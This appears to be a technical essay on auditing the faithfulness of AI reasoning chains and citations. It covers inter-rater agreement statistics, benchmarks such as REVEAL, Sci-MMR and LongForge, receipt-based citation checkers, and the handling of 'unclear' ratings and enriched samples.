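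Jacovi and colleagues looked at every step on which fewer than three of the five reviewers chose the same label. Among 199 such attribution steps, 24% involved the boundaries between labels. Another 26% involved general knowledge that some reviewers applied and others didn't, such as whether an animal that has prey can be called a predator. Among 52 logic steps, 42% contained a calculation or unit conversion that was hard to verify, and 29% came after an invalid inference. The protocol had a rule for steps that follow an invalid inference, but reviewers apparently still found it hard to separate them from the earlier mistake.

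Jacovi and colleagues moved every answer with at least one low-agreement step to a separate set called REVEAL-Open, because a chain of reasoning can't have a final verdict while one of its steps is in dispute. This affected 18% of answers. The published counts imply that only about 6% of all steps were low-agreement, so most of the steps in REVEAL-Open had a majority label.

Publishing the disputed answers separately with all five ratings is better than deleting them or forcing a label on them. However, separating them makes the main set easier, and Jacovi and colleagues tested automatic checkers only on that set, so the checkers' scores reflect performance on chains that people can agree about. Auditors who separate disputed items should calculate alpha beforehand, because removing the disputes would automatically raise it.

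Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, instead selected difficult cases by running three model judges over a large pool of reasoning chains and building their test set from chains on which the judges disagreed. Two reviewers then rated every step as faithful or unfaithful to the documents the model had received. Cohen's kappa was 0.82 for these labels and 0.75 for the type of error. Agreement was much higher than in REVEAL, even though the cases were chosen to be hard for models. Possible reasons are that there were only two main labels, that the documents were the ones the model had worked from, and that reviewers could first reject chains they thought unsuitable for the task. It is unclear which mattered most.

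A GRACE step is faithful if its claims appear directly in the documents or follow from them by valid deduction. This definition merges REVEAL's questions about attribution and logic, which is simpler for reviewers. Read strictly, though, it would make step 3 of the Fleming chain unfaithful, because the spans don't establish when he discovered penicillin. One bad citation would then count as two errors, and a longer chain built on it could contain several more.

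### Sci-MMR: looking for reference steps in an answer

*Sci-MMR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) checks reasoning steps in the opposite direction, from a reference argument to the model's answer. The benchmark has 235 questions about figures in scientific papers. Each question has a graph of the argument, in which evidence nodes (observations from a figure) support intermediate claims, which support a final conclusion. Experts checked the graphs. A model judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then decided whether a model's answer expressed each evidence node and each intermediate claim.

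The rated steps here come from the reference, not the model, so this method can find steps that an answer left out, which a citation check can't do. But it gives full marks to an answer that contains every reference node plus an invented observation, as long as the conclusion is unaffected. The Fleming chain would also score well because it contains both the year of birth and the year of discovery, and the quality of the second citation would not be checked. An answer that reached the right conclusion by another valid route could lose marks, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that each graph is only one plausible reconstruction of a paper's argument.

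The human audit tested the judge on 384 answers, four from every combination of eight models, three levels of difficulty and four settings: captions only, full figures, figures with the evidence written out, and figures with a cropping tool. This gives 128 answers at each level of difficulty, although the benchmark has 62 easy, 92 medium and 81 hard questions. The raw averages in the audit therefore don't describe the benchmark as a whole. Four answers per combination are also too few to show how well the judge handles a particular model in a particular setting.

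Four reviewers with master's-level scientific backgrounds did the rating. Three of them rated each answer, and the four possible groups of three took turns. By calculation, each group rated 96 answers, each reviewer rated 288, and any two reviewers had 192 in common. This costs a quarter less than having all four rate everything, and it still allows a direct comparison between every pair, so an unusually lenient reviewer would stand out. A fifth person with a doctorate settled the disputed labels, consulting the source paper and the graph where necessary. Li and colleagues calculated agreement from the labels before that stage:

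| What reviewers judged | Decisions | All three agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer expresses an evidence node | 1,253 | 83% | 0.77 |
| Whether it expresses an intermediate claim | 273 | 86% | 0.76 |
| Whether its conclusion matches the reference | 384 | 91% | 0.80 |

The reported percentages are for "exact" agreement, meaning that all three reviewers gave the same label. This is stricter than pairwise agreement, because when one of three reviewers dissents on a yes-or-no question, the other two still agree. The 83% unanimity therefore corresponds to about 89% pairwise agreement (calculated from the published figure). The 1,253 evidence decisions come from only 384 answers, and decisions about the same answer are not independent.

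Reviewers agreed most often about the conclusion, probably because they had a reference conclusion to compare it with. Steps that combine evidence can be much harder to rate. In *BrainTRACE* (2026), two reviewers scored six stages of reasoning about brain scans. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was between 0.65 and 0.94 for the first five stages and 0.31 for the final synthesis. The audit had only 60 steps in total, so the figure for any one stage is very uncertain.

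Li and colleagues don't report hiding any field from the audit reviewers. The reviewers must have seen the gold nodes and the gold conclusion, since their task was to match answers to them. Li and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers could also see the model's name, the setting or Gemini's verdict. The only blinding they describe took place earlier, during the construction of the benchmark, when a second expert checked each question without seeing the first expert's decision. The audit has independent ratings and sensible adjudication, but the published description doesn't support calling it blinded.

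Gemini matched the adjudicated human labels on 85% of evidence nodes and 87% of intermediate claims. On average, both the humans and Gemini found 54% of the required evidence in an answer. Since the averages match despite disagreement on 15% of evidence nodes, Gemini must have marked missing evidence as present about as often as it marked present evidence as missing. This is more reassuring for ranking models than for checking whether a particular step is present.

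The published Cohen's kappa for this comparison on evidence nodes is 0.80, but with yes-or-no labels, the reported 85% agreement can't produce a kappa above about 0.72, even allowing for rounding. Either one of the two figures is wrong or Li and colleagues calculated them in different ways. The human figures are consistent with each other, since 83% unanimity with roughly balanced labels gives a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.77.

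### LongForge and Gwet's AC1

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongForge*, audited something closer to the Fleming problem. They wanted to measure the quality of question-and-answer training data about long documents. Their analyser, a program that calls a language model, splits an answer into sentences and links each one to the document spans or earlier sentences it depends on. It then calculates the number of spans the answer uses, the length of the longest chain, the share of steps that follow from their inputs, and the share of the question that the answer covers.

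Two PhD students independently checked 346 of these reconstructions. For each measure, a reviewer worked out a value before seeing the analyser's, then rated the difference as none, minor or major. Working out a value first takes little effort and partly protects against anchoring. The protection is only partial because the reviewers worked from the analyser's own graph and had seen both values by the time they decided whether a difference was minor.

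The two reviewers chose the same rating, out of three options, in at least 95.7% of samples for three of the measures, but in only 67.1% for the share of supported steps. Chen and colleagues found that the disagreements centred on whether individual steps were supported. People can evidently count spans and links consistently, but they have more difficulty judging whether the evidence supports a step, which is the main purpose of a citation audit.

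When Chen and colleagues merged "none" and "minor" into one category, agreement on that measure rose to 90.8%. They also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, the estimate is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of all ratings that carry one of the labels. This estimate shrinks as one label becomes dominant, so AC1 stays high where kappa would fall.

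The AC1 here is 0.893, which looks excellent. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Second reviewer: none or minor | Second reviewer: major |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: none or minor | 304 | 6 |
| First reviewer: major | 26 | 10 |

About 92.5% of all ratings are "none or minor", so chance agreement is 2 × 0.925 × 0.075, or 0.14, under AC1 but 0.86 under Cohen's kappa. Kappa is only about 0.34, and alpha is about the same. At least one reviewer found a major error in 42 samples, but both did in only 10 of them. AC1 is high because the reviewers agreed about the many acceptable samples, while kappa is low because they seldom agreed about which ones were bad. The low agreement on bad samples matters more to someone using the audit to find faulty reasoning.

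Some researchers defend AC1 because kappa can be unstable when one label is rare. But *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the underlying model and doesn't repair the same measurement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also advises against applying Landis and Koch's labels for kappa to AC1, so the AC1 of 0.893 shouldn't be read as "almost perfect". An audit that reports AC1 should include the table of counts beside it.

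### From step ratings to a verdict on the chain

REVEAL counts a chain as correct only if every relevant step is correct, so the Fleming chain fails because of step 2. This rule is strict. In REVEAL's main set, 87.5% of logic steps were correct and 43.8% of attribution steps had full support, but only 200 of 1,002 answers passed.

Chen and colleagues instead use the share of supported steps, so the Fleming chain scores two out of three. The share is useful for comparing systems, but it can mislead someone relying on a single answer. A ten-step chain with one unsupported step scores 90%, even if the conclusion depends entirely on that step.

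Chen and colleagues have a practical reason for being lenient with long chains. The analyser and a human reviewer agreed on 92.8% of step judgements, and the median sample had six steps. If disagreements were independent, the two would agree on all six steps only about 64% of the time (0.928⁶). A rule that rejects a chain for one bad step would then reject many long chains because of rating errors. When filtering new training data, they require every step to be supported in chains of one or two steps, 85% in chains of three to five, and 75% in longer ones. They describe this as allowing a long chain one questionable step, but the thresholds allow none in chains of three to five steps, since four out of five is only 80%, and two in a chain of eight.

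That tolerance makes sense for a filter, which is still useful if some bad examples get through. In an evidence audit, it would hide the failures the audit is meant to find. Using more reviewers per step, or adjudicating the steps that decide the verdict, would address the rating errors without lowering the standard.

An audit can also consider which steps the conclusion uses. If the Fleming chain had included an unsupported remark about his knighthood, the calculation of his age wouldn't depend on it. REVEAL partly accounts for this by ignoring irrelevant steps, but reviewers called 98.6% of steps relevant, so it ignored very few. A narrower test would be to ask whether the conclusion would still follow without the step.

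With an "unclear" label, the verdict for the steps that the conclusion needs could work like this:

- If any of them is unsupported or draws a faulty inference, the chain is unsupported.
- If none of them fails but at least one is unclear, the chain is unclear.
- If all of them pass, the chain is supported.

Step 1 of the Fleming chain is supported, step 2 is unsupported, and step 3 is a correct inference that needs no evidence span. The verdict for the whole chain is "unsupported", and the report should name step 2 as the first failure. A developer can then see that the arithmetic was correct and the citation needs replacing, perhaps with the next sentence of the same article.

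The verdict doesn't depend on the final answer, which in this case is right. Pham and colleagues found that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reached the correct answer. Raters should therefore not see the gold answer until they have rated all the steps.

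## An audit of 384 claims and cited spans: valid citations that do not support the claim

A program can check, without a reviewer, whether a cited passage exists and whether the model copied it correctly, and it can do this for every citation with very little computation. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, built such a program for agents, which are models that search, open documents and use other tools before answering. They also ran a blinded audit of 384 pairs, each consisting of a claim and a cited span, and found that a passing result gives a reader very little information about whether the span supports the claim.

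### What a program can check

In this system, every claim comes with a receipt, a record that contains the identity of the source document, the exact quote, the *offsets* (the character positions where the quote starts and ends) and a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if any character changes. The program cuts the passage out of a stored copy of the source at those positions, compares it with the quote and recomputes the hash. Other fields tie the receipt to the claim as the agent worded it, to the agent's sequence of actions and to the version of the document it opened. If everything matches, and the software that recorded the run is trustworthy, the passage is in the source and the agent cited it for this claim. But none of these checks compares the meaning of the claim with the meaning of the passage. The sentence about the mould would pass all of them as a citation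 for "Alexander Fleming came from Scotland", because the encyclopedia contains that sentence.

Hu and colleagues tampered with 16 valid receipts in ten different ways. Nine damaged the record, for example by changing the quote or shifting the offsets, and the program rejected all 144 damaged receipts. The tenth used claims that the passage didn't support but that shared many words with it, and the program accepted all 16. Its only test of support was whether at least half of the words in the claim also appeared in the span. By that rule, "Alexander Fleming came from Scotland" fails against the mould sentence, which contains only two of its five words, "Fleming" and "from", but "Fleming came from Scotland" passes because the same two words are half of its four.

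The same gap appears in ordinary model output. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to attach a word-for-word quote from a medical guideline to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quote to 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. Nearly all the others had partial support. When Zhang and colleagues looked for better quotes in the guideline sections the model had read, the share with full support rose to 85.1%. The model had usually read the evidence and quoted too little of it, which a check for accurate copying can't detect.

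*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, has a separate check for each problem. A model judge checked 3,342 citations from DeepSeek-V4 that led to real papers and found that 41.2% supported the claim, 45.8% supported part of it and 13.1% pointed to the wrong paper. The judge read only titles and abstracts, so some of the partial ratings may be too harsh.

### Two reviewers and an adjudicator

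For the human audit, Hu and colleagues took claims and spans from material they had not used to develop their checkers. Two reviewers independently rated each pair as supported, contradicted, incomplete or unsupported. For the main results, the researchers grouped the last three labels as "unsupported". They froze the rubric in advance so that nobody could adjust a definition after seeing which checker it favoured.

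The reviewers saw the claim and the passage in random order. They did not see which document the passage came from, which model or agent policy had produced the pair, how it had scored, what answer the agent gave or whether that answer was correct. Hiding the document stops a reviewer from trusting a passage because it comes from a famous journal. It probably also makes some pairs harder to rate, since a document's title can show who "he" refers to in a passage.

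Reviewers first practised on examples of paraphrases, swapped names, wrong numbers, mismatched dates, insufficient evidence and claims that combine several facts. Hu and colleagues excluded these examples from the results. Reviewers who have just learned the right answers to examples will agree on them more often than on new ones.

If a claim cited several spans, the researchers paired it with each span separately and counted it as supported if at least one span was enough to support it alone. This is too strict for a claim such as "Fleming was 47 when he discovered penicillin", which needs one span for his date of birth and another for the date of the discovery. Rating the spans together would avoid the problem.

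A third person adjudicated the disagreements and recorded a reason for each decision. The adjudicator saw the pair and both labels, but not the policy or the scores. Seeing both labels makes it easier to identify what the reviewers disagreed about, but it also encourages the adjudicator to choose one of them when both may be wrong. The adjudicator never sees pairs on which the reviewers made the same mistake. Adding some agreed pairs to the adjudicator's packet, with the labels removed, would be an easy way to look for such mistakes.

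A common alternative is to drop the claims on which reviewers disagree. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GANDR*, built a system that writes legal answers and flags claims with inadequate citations. Two law-trained reviewers, blind to the system's verdicts, rated 148 claims and agreed on 131. Qian and colleagues tested the system on only those 131 and reported that 80% of its flags were correct. The published rates fit only one set of counts, in which 77 of 96 flags were correct and the system had also flagged 15 of the 17 dropped claims. Depending on how an adjudicator had settled those 15, between 69% and 83% of all the flags could have been correct.

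### Results

Cohen's kappa between the two main reviewers was 0.834, with a 95% interval from 0.789 to 0.879. That is high for ratings of support, although the even mix of labels raised it.

Hu and colleagues compared five automatic checkers with the final human labels. The counts here are calculated from their published rates:

| Checker | Supported pairs accepted | Unsupported pairs accepted | Precision |
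|---|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt only | 190 of 192 | 180 of 192 (94%) | 0.51 |
| Word overlap | 170 of 192 | 62 of 192 (32%) | 0.73 |
| Entailment model | 167 of 192 | 28 of 192 (15%) | 0.86 |
| Model judge | 170 of 192 | 23 of 192 (12%) | 0.88 |
| Rule-based checker | 164 of 192 | 14 of 192 (7.3%) | 0.92 |

*Precision* is the share of accepted pairs that are supported. *False acceptance* is the share of unsupported pairs that the checker accepts. An *entailment model* is a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Accepting every pair would give a precision of 0.50, so checking the receipt barely improves precision.

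The rule-based checker starts with word overlap and adds four tests. Every number, name and date in the claim must also appear in the span, and the two texts must not contain opposing words from a list of 23 pairs, such as "opened" and "closed". As Hu and colleagues added the tests one by one, false acceptance fell from 32% to 24%, 17%, 11% and 7.3%. The checker would reject "Fleming came from Scotland" because the span doesn't mention Scotland. But by the published rules it should accept "Fleming killed the bacteria in September 1928" because the span contains all those words, even though the mould killed the bacteria. Fifteen of the 23 opposing pairs are colours, so the list would be little help with most contradictions.

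The rule-based checker made 42 mistakes and the model judge made 45, a difference too small to establish which is better overall. If the reported kappa refers to the yes-or-no labels, as the methods section suggests, the reviewers disagreed on about 32 pairs, and the adjudicator could have reversed the ranking by deciding a few of them differently. The model judge rejected fewer good citations than the rule-based checker but accepted more bad ones.

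The table's totals of 192 can be worked out from the published rates. Let $s$ be the share of pairs that are supported. The rule-based checker accepts 0.8542 of the supported pairs and 0.0729 of the unsupported ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.8542\,s}{0.8542\,s + 0.0729\,(1-s)}$$

Its published precision is 0.9213, which gives $s$ = 0.50, or 192 pairs of each kind. The other four checkers' rates fit the same split.

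An exactly even split is suspicious in a sample that is meant to come straight from agents' output. Even if half of all citations were supported, a random sample of 384 would split evenly only about 4% of the time. Hu and colleagues presumably balanced the set, but they don't explain how, so the split shouldn't be read as an estimate of how often agents cite bad evidence.

### When a pair can't be decided

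The reviewers had four labels and no "unclear" option. If no reviewer could decide how to label a claim-span pair from the span alone, Hu and colleagues counted it as unsupported and added a separate ambiguity tag.

A good argument for this rule is that a citation should let a reader verify the claim, and a span that leaves a careful reader undecided does not. Unlike the AIS rule for flagged items, the rule also keeps every pair in the denominator.

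But the rule groups inadequate evidence with other problems, such as a badly worded claim or a gap in the rubric. It also penalizes any checker that accepts one of these pairs. Suppose that 12 of the 192 unsupported pairs had the tag and the rule-based checker accepted 6 of them. Excluding the tagged pairs would lower its false acceptance rate from 7.3% to 4.4% (8 of 180). Hu and colleagues don't report how many pairs had the tag, so readers can't calculate the actual difference. An audit that uses the rule should publish that count and give results with and without the tagged pairs.

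Claims that something is absent are a particular problem. Qian and colleagues describe a legal answer which claimed that a contract "does not address ownership of intellectual property" and cited a clause about sharing revenue. No single clause can prove that a topic is missing from the whole contract, so a strict rule will reject such claims even when they are true. It would be better to report these claims separately or let reviewers see the whole document.

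*InsightRAG* (2026), a system for writing surveys of scientific papers, takes the strict approach further by counting any unverifiable reference as unsupported without running its model judge. Its support rate therefore does not distinguish sources that could not be checked from sources that the judge found inadequate. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, instead has a "Not Determined" label for vague claims, claims that depend on outside knowledge, and claims that the manuscript neither supports nor contradicts. If the third condition applied to cited spans, the mould sentence would make the claim about Scotland "Not Determined". That label suits a check of whether a claim is right, but in a citation audit it would hide an ordinary bad citation.

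### Precision when most citations are good

Half of the pairs in this audit were unsupported, but the rate in real output may be much lower. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found unsupported rates from about 3% to 14–18% on the same agents' output, depending on how strict the automatic checker was. Much of the increase came from strict checkers rejecting good citations.

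Suppose that 900 of 1,000 pairs are supported and the rule-based checker has the same error rates as before. It accepts about 769 of the 900 supported pairs and 7 of the 100 unsupported ones. Its precision is 769/776, or 0.99, compared with 0.92 in the audit, only because there are fewer unsupported pairs for it to accept by mistake. For the same reason, the precision of checking only for a valid receipt rises from 0.51 to 0.90, the same as accepting every pair.

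Rejections also become less reliable. In the audit, 178 of the checker's 206 rejections (86%) were correct. In the new population, it rejects 131 supported pairs and 93 unsupported ones, so only 41% of its rejections are correct. A developer who used the checker to find bad citations would mostly review good ones.

Adding supported pairs doesn't change the false acceptance rate, because its denominator contains only unsupported pairs. Medical researchers similarly distinguish a test's error rates among people with and without a disease from the chance that a positive result is correct. They usually treat the error rates as stable, while the chance that a positive result is correct depends on how common the disease is. Error rates can still change if the cases are different. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*,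 warn that tests often perform differently outside the population in which researchers developed them. The rule-based checker catches wrong dates easily, but it would do much worse on a set full of claims like "Fleming killed the bacteria".

Hu and colleagues partly tested for this by trying the checker on error types they had excluded from its development, including unfamiliar aliases, unit conversions and negated paraphrases. False acceptance was 9.4%, which is within the 95% interval of 4.4% to 11.9% around the original 7.3%. This is encouraging, although the same researchers chose both sets of errors.

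Which rates carry over to normal use also depends on how the auditors chose the sample. Qian and colleagues selected 37 claims for each of their system's four verdicts, three of which are flags, so the system had flagged three-quarters of the sample by design. The share of flags that were correct is therefore safer to carry over than recall, as long as the mix of flag types stays similar. The system's reported recall, the share of inadequate citations that it flagged, was 87.5%, but the reviewers found fault with 11 of the 35 agreed claims that it had passed. If the system passed three-quarters of claims in normal use, its recall would be only about 46%.

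When auditors know how likely each item was to enter the sample, they can correct for uneven sampling. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of numbers in papers written by AI agents, deliberately oversampled claims that its checker had certified. To estimate precision and recall for all claims, it weighted each sampled claim by the inverse of its probability of selection, so a claim with a one-in-ten chance of selection counts ten times.

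Auditors can also use a checker's error rates to estimate how many citations are supported in a new set without rating it by hand. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard formula:

$$\text{share supported} = \frac{\text{share accepted} - \text{false acceptance}}{\text{recall} - \text{false acceptance}}$$

In the example with 1,000 pairs, the rule-based checker accepts 77.6%. The formula gives (0.776 − 0.073)/(0.854 − 0.073), which recovers the true figure of 90%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing error rates for another model assumes the judge errs at the same rates on both models' output. The estimate also becomes unstable when the denominator is small. For receipt validity the denominator is only 0.052, so a change of one percentage point in the share of valid receipts would move the estimated support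 rate by about 19 points.

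## An audit of 50 rationales: what an unclear rating means

Zhang and Wu offered an "unclear" option in a blinded audit of 50 outputs from question-answering systems. Their blind reviewer used it three times, and leaving out those three items raises the agreement between their two reviewers from 88% to 93.6%. How to treat such ratings depends on why the reviewer couldn't decide, which the rating alone doesn't record.

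### Changing only the rationale

The audit checks the experiments in which Zhang and Wu altered only the rationale sent to a verifying model. They ran the model on each of 400 questions five times: with no rationale, the original, a harmless paraphrase, a version with a wrong name, date or place swapped in, and a version rewritten to point to a different answer. Each time, the model returned a final answer and a yes-or-no judgement of whether the output was supported.

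Paraphrasing changed the support judgement on 1% to 4% of questions, depending on the dataset, which is close to the 1.5% that changed when Zhang and Wu ran the same input twice. The two kinds of corruption changed it on 34% to 55% of questions. These figures fell to 10% to 22% when the prompt no longer told the model to check the rationale.

These figures show that the model reacts to errors in a rationale, but they don't measure whether its decisions are right. If a rationale names the wrong city, rejecting the output may be correct even though the answer is fine. Some of the corruptions were also faulty, because a model wrote them. Zhang and Wu checked 48 and found 42 valid. The verifying model still accepted the output in 16 of those 42 cases.

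### The four groups

Two people labelled each output in the 50-item audit in separate passes. Zhang and Wu describe only the second pass as blind and use its labels as their main human labels. The second reviewer couldn't see the model's verdict or the sampling group, and labelled each answer and its rationale together as "supported", "unsupported" or "unclear".

These counts are calculated from the published percentages:

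| Group | Items | Model: supported | Blind reviewer: supported | Same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted rationale, model switched to "unsupported" | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Corrupted rationale, model kept "supported" | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless paraphrase | 10 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Original rationale | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| All | 50 | 29 | 19 | 37 |

The model and the reviewer agreed on 37 of 50 items (74%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Overall agreement looks mediocre, but in almost every group it was either high or low. The reviewer nearly always rejected the corrupted rationales that the model rejected, but agreed on only one of the ten that the model accepted. With so few items, the 95% interval around that 10% runs from about 2% to 40%, but even 40% is far below the agreement in the other groups.

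### Why 74% describes only the sample

This is an *enriched sample*, meaning that Zhang and Wu deliberately included many items of the kinds they wanted to study. They chose 20 items because the model had changed its answer and 10 because it hadn't. The 74% therefore depends on how many items they took from each group. If they had chosen 10 of the first kind and 20 of the second, with the same rates within each group, it would have been 57%.

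The rates published for the full experiment give a rough idea of how often each verdict occurs. Among the 800 corrupted rationales, the model switched to "unsupported" on 333 and returned "supported" on 404. The audit sampled twice as many "unsupported" cases as "supported" ones. The model and reviewer agreed on 67% of the audit's 30 corrupted items, but weighting the two groups by their sizes in the experiment lowers that to about 48%.

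Neither figure applies to ordinary use, because 30 of the 50 rationales in the audit were deliberately corrupted. Zhang and Wu also examined 100 unaltered rationales and found that 11 were unfaithful to the evidence.

Enrichment was still a sensible choice. A random sample of 50 ordinary outputs would have contained five or six bad rationales, and the model would have caught some of them, leaving very few missed ones to study. Zhang and Wu wanted to know whether the model's acceptance of bad rationales was a real failure, and ten targeted items test that better than 50 random ones. They call the pooled agreement "only descriptive" and rightly publish the results by group. An audit of this kind should also publish the size of each group in the full set of outputs, so that readers can weight the results themselves.

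### What happens to the three unclear items

The two human passes agreed on 44 of the 50 items, with a kappa of 0.77. Zhang and Wu also report agreement without the unclear ratings, which is 93.6% with a kappa of 0.87. The only counts that fit are 44 out of 47, so the three excluded items were all disagreements. They made up half of the six disagreements in the audit.

The published figures also show that only the blind reviewer was unsure about the three dropped items. The kappa of 0.52 between the model and the blind reviewer is possible only if that reviewer chose "unclear" exactly three times, and those must be the dropped items. The first reviewer gave each of them a definite label, so the two reviewers applied the instructions differently. The 93.6% is a fair measure of how often they agreed when both reached a decision, but it shouldn't replace the 88%.

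Unclear ratings also lower the model's measured agreement with the reviewer. The model had no "unclear" option, so the three items the reviewer rated unclear automatically counted as disagreements. Excluding them raises agreement from 74% to 79%.

Zhang and Wu report that the blind reviewer marked nine of the ten accepted corruptions "unsupported or unclear". The reviewer rejected at least seven of the nine outright, so the combined label doesn't hide a weak result, as it could if all nine were unclear. At most two were unclear, because none of the three unclear items was in the group of 20, and the counts for the paraphrases work out only if one was a paraphrase.

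### Five reasons for choosing "unclear"

Nothing in the published results explains why the reviewer couldn't decide about those three outputs. In an audit of cited spans, there are at least five possibilities, which call for different responses. The examples are invented:

| Why the reviewer can't decide | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The span has two reasonable readings | Step: "Fleming was a Scot." Span: "Fleming had come to London from Scotland." | Keep the rating as "unclear" |
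| Context is missing | Span: "He was born at Lochfield farm in Ayrshire," with the previous sentence cut off | Restore the text and ask again, if the organisers cut it |
| The step is unintelligible | Step: "It was there before the other one." | Record "not understandable" before showing the span |
| The reviewer lacks expertise | Step: "Penicillin stops bacteria from building cell walls." Span: "The drug acylates the transpeptidases that cross-link peptidoglycan." | Give the item to someone who knows biochemistry |
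| The span doesn't contain the answer | Step: "Fleming was a Scot." Span: the sentence about the mould | Record "unsupported" |

Only the first row describes a lasting uncertainty about whether the span supports the step. The second may be the organisers' fault, and the fourth depends on which reviewer received the item. In the last row, the reviewer has no reason to be unsure and has confused support with truth.

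An audit that reports only "6% unclear" adds all of these together. A developer can't tell from that figure whether to fix the citations, revise the audit packet or choose different reviewers.

### Keeping unassessable claims in the count

*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a rubric that separates some of these cases. KLM specifies the record that should accompany an AI answer so that someone can later inspect the evidence behind it. Reviewers would score each claim 2 if the attached evidence fully supports it, 1 for partial support and 0 for none. They would mark a claim U, for "unassessable", if it has evidence attached but access restrictions, missing content or insufficient context prevent a defensible judgement. A claim with no evidence attached would go into a separate category, "missing binding".

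Ozturk and Aydiner stress that U is not a low score. But U and missing-binding claims stay in the denominator of the main measure. If $N$ is the number of claims, $N_2$ the number scored 2, and $N_A$ the number with evidence that reviewers could assess, then

$$\text{claim support rate} = \frac{N_2}{N} \qquad \text{conditional support rate} = \frac{N_2}{N_A} \qquad \text{assessment coverage} = \frac{N_A}{N}$$

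Suppose reviewers examine 100 claims and score 60 of them 2, 10 of them 1 and 10 of them 0. Another 12 are rated U, and 8 have no evidence. The claim support rate is 60%, the conditional rate is 75% and coverage is 80%. Now suppose the links behind the 10 claims scored 0 stop working, so those claims become U. The conditional rate rises to 86%, although the system has only become harder to check. The claim support rate stays at 60%, and coverage falls to 70%. The proposal therefore makes the claim support rate its primary measure and never reports the conditional rate without coverage.

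The proposal measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha on the scores 0, 1 and 2 only, and reports the frequency of U and the agreement on it separately. Including U in the scale would make little sense because it doesn't fall between "partial" and "none". The separate report is essential because if one reviewer scores a claim 2 and another marks it U, alpha excludes the pair, just as Zhang and Wu's 93.6% excluded the three disagreements.

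The rubric has no code for a readable span with two meanings or for a reviewer who lacks the necessary expertise, though auditors would have to document their reviewers' training. Ozturk and Aydiner propose the rubric but report no completed evaluation that used it. Both work for the organisation that develops the system they describe, so an outside test would be especially useful.

### When "unknown" is the right answer

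In some tasks, "not enough information" can be the correct answer. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied decisions that follow explicit rules, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit, in *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* Each condition in a rule can be Satisfied, Not satisfied or Unknown, where Unknown means there isn't enough evidence to tell whether the condition is met. They edited one piece of evidence at a time and recorded whether the condition and the final decision changed.

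Suppose a rule requires the applicant to have a job, and an edit deletes the only sentence about employment. A reviewer can then be sure that the condition is Unknown. If the edit instead leaves "she helps out at her brother's shop most weeks", reviewers may be unable to decide whether this counts as a job. Recording that doubt as Unknown would misrepresent a problem with the item as a fact about the applicant. In their human audit, Zhang and colleagues kept unresolved ambiguity separate from the task label Unknown.

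Three reviewers independently examined each of 400 pairs, made up of a case before and after an edit. They saw the rule, the evidence, both versions of the case, and the original labels, which they took as correct. They did not see the reference labels for the edited case, any model's judgement, or one another's answers. They learned what kind of edit the researchers had intended only after judging the condition, so that it would not anchor their judgement. They then settled disagreements by going back to the text, and recorded their reasons.

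The settled human labels matched the existing condition labels on 363 of 400 pairs (90.75%) and the existing decisions on 385 (96.25%). The second figure is higher because an error about one condition often doesn't change the decision. For example, an applicant who fails another requirement gets rejected whether or not she has a job. Because the researchers drew the 400 pairs at random from all 6,913, these rates estimate the quality of the whole collection before it was corrected. They also ran a separate review of 400 pairs that targeted error-prone edits, which they describe as a way to find errors and not as an unbiased estimate of the error rate.

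Neither percentage measures how often the three reviewers agreed with one another. The distinction was worth drawing, but the published results include no count of ambiguous pairs, so readers can't tell how often it mattered.

### Unclear labels from models

In Zhang and Wu's audit, a person was unsure and the model had to decide. *CausalVerify* (Zhang, Parra and colleagues, 2026) had the reverse problem. Part of the benchmark tests whether models can recognise an economics paper's method and the direction of the effect it studies. The reference labels for the 259 papers in this part come from votes by four language models, only three of which voted on direction.

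To check these labels, one person read 30 of the original papers without seeing the votes, the consensus or any model's output. Nine papers had no consensus on direction. On the other 21, the person matched the consensus on 10, with a kappa of 0.29. In nine of the 11 mismatches, the consensus label was "unclear" and the person had given a definite one. Dropping those nine would leave 10 matches out of 12, so agreement is poor or fairly good depending on whether "unclear" counts as an answer.

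Zhang and colleagues count it as one, and they publish the breakdown, so readers can see both. Nobody can tell whether the models were too cautious or the person read a clear direction into papers that don't have one. A second reader would have helped, because two people independently giving the same definite answer is good evidence that a paper has a clear direction.

The audit kept a paper in the comparison when the models agreed on "unclear", which usually produced a mismatch, but dropped it when their votes produced no consensus. For the method labels, five of the 30 papers had no consensus, so the 18 matches are 60% of all the papers or 72% of the 25 with a label.

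This sample was enriched too. The vote on method had been weak in 21 of the 30 papers (70%), compared with 45% of the full collection. The person matched all nine labels that at least three of the four models had agreed on, but only nine of the other 21. Weighting the two groups by their shares of the full collection raises the match rate from 60% to about 74%. The same correction lowered the figure for Zhang and Wu's corrupted rationales, so readers can't assume that an enriched sample always makes results look worse.

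In a second audit, a person read 50 outputs of statistical code to find the estimated effect in each. The person flagged 15 outputs as having more than one plausible answer, and separately recorded six in which they found no estimated effect. An evidence audit can likewise record the support rating in one field and doubts in another.

### Cochrane's tool for judging clinical trials

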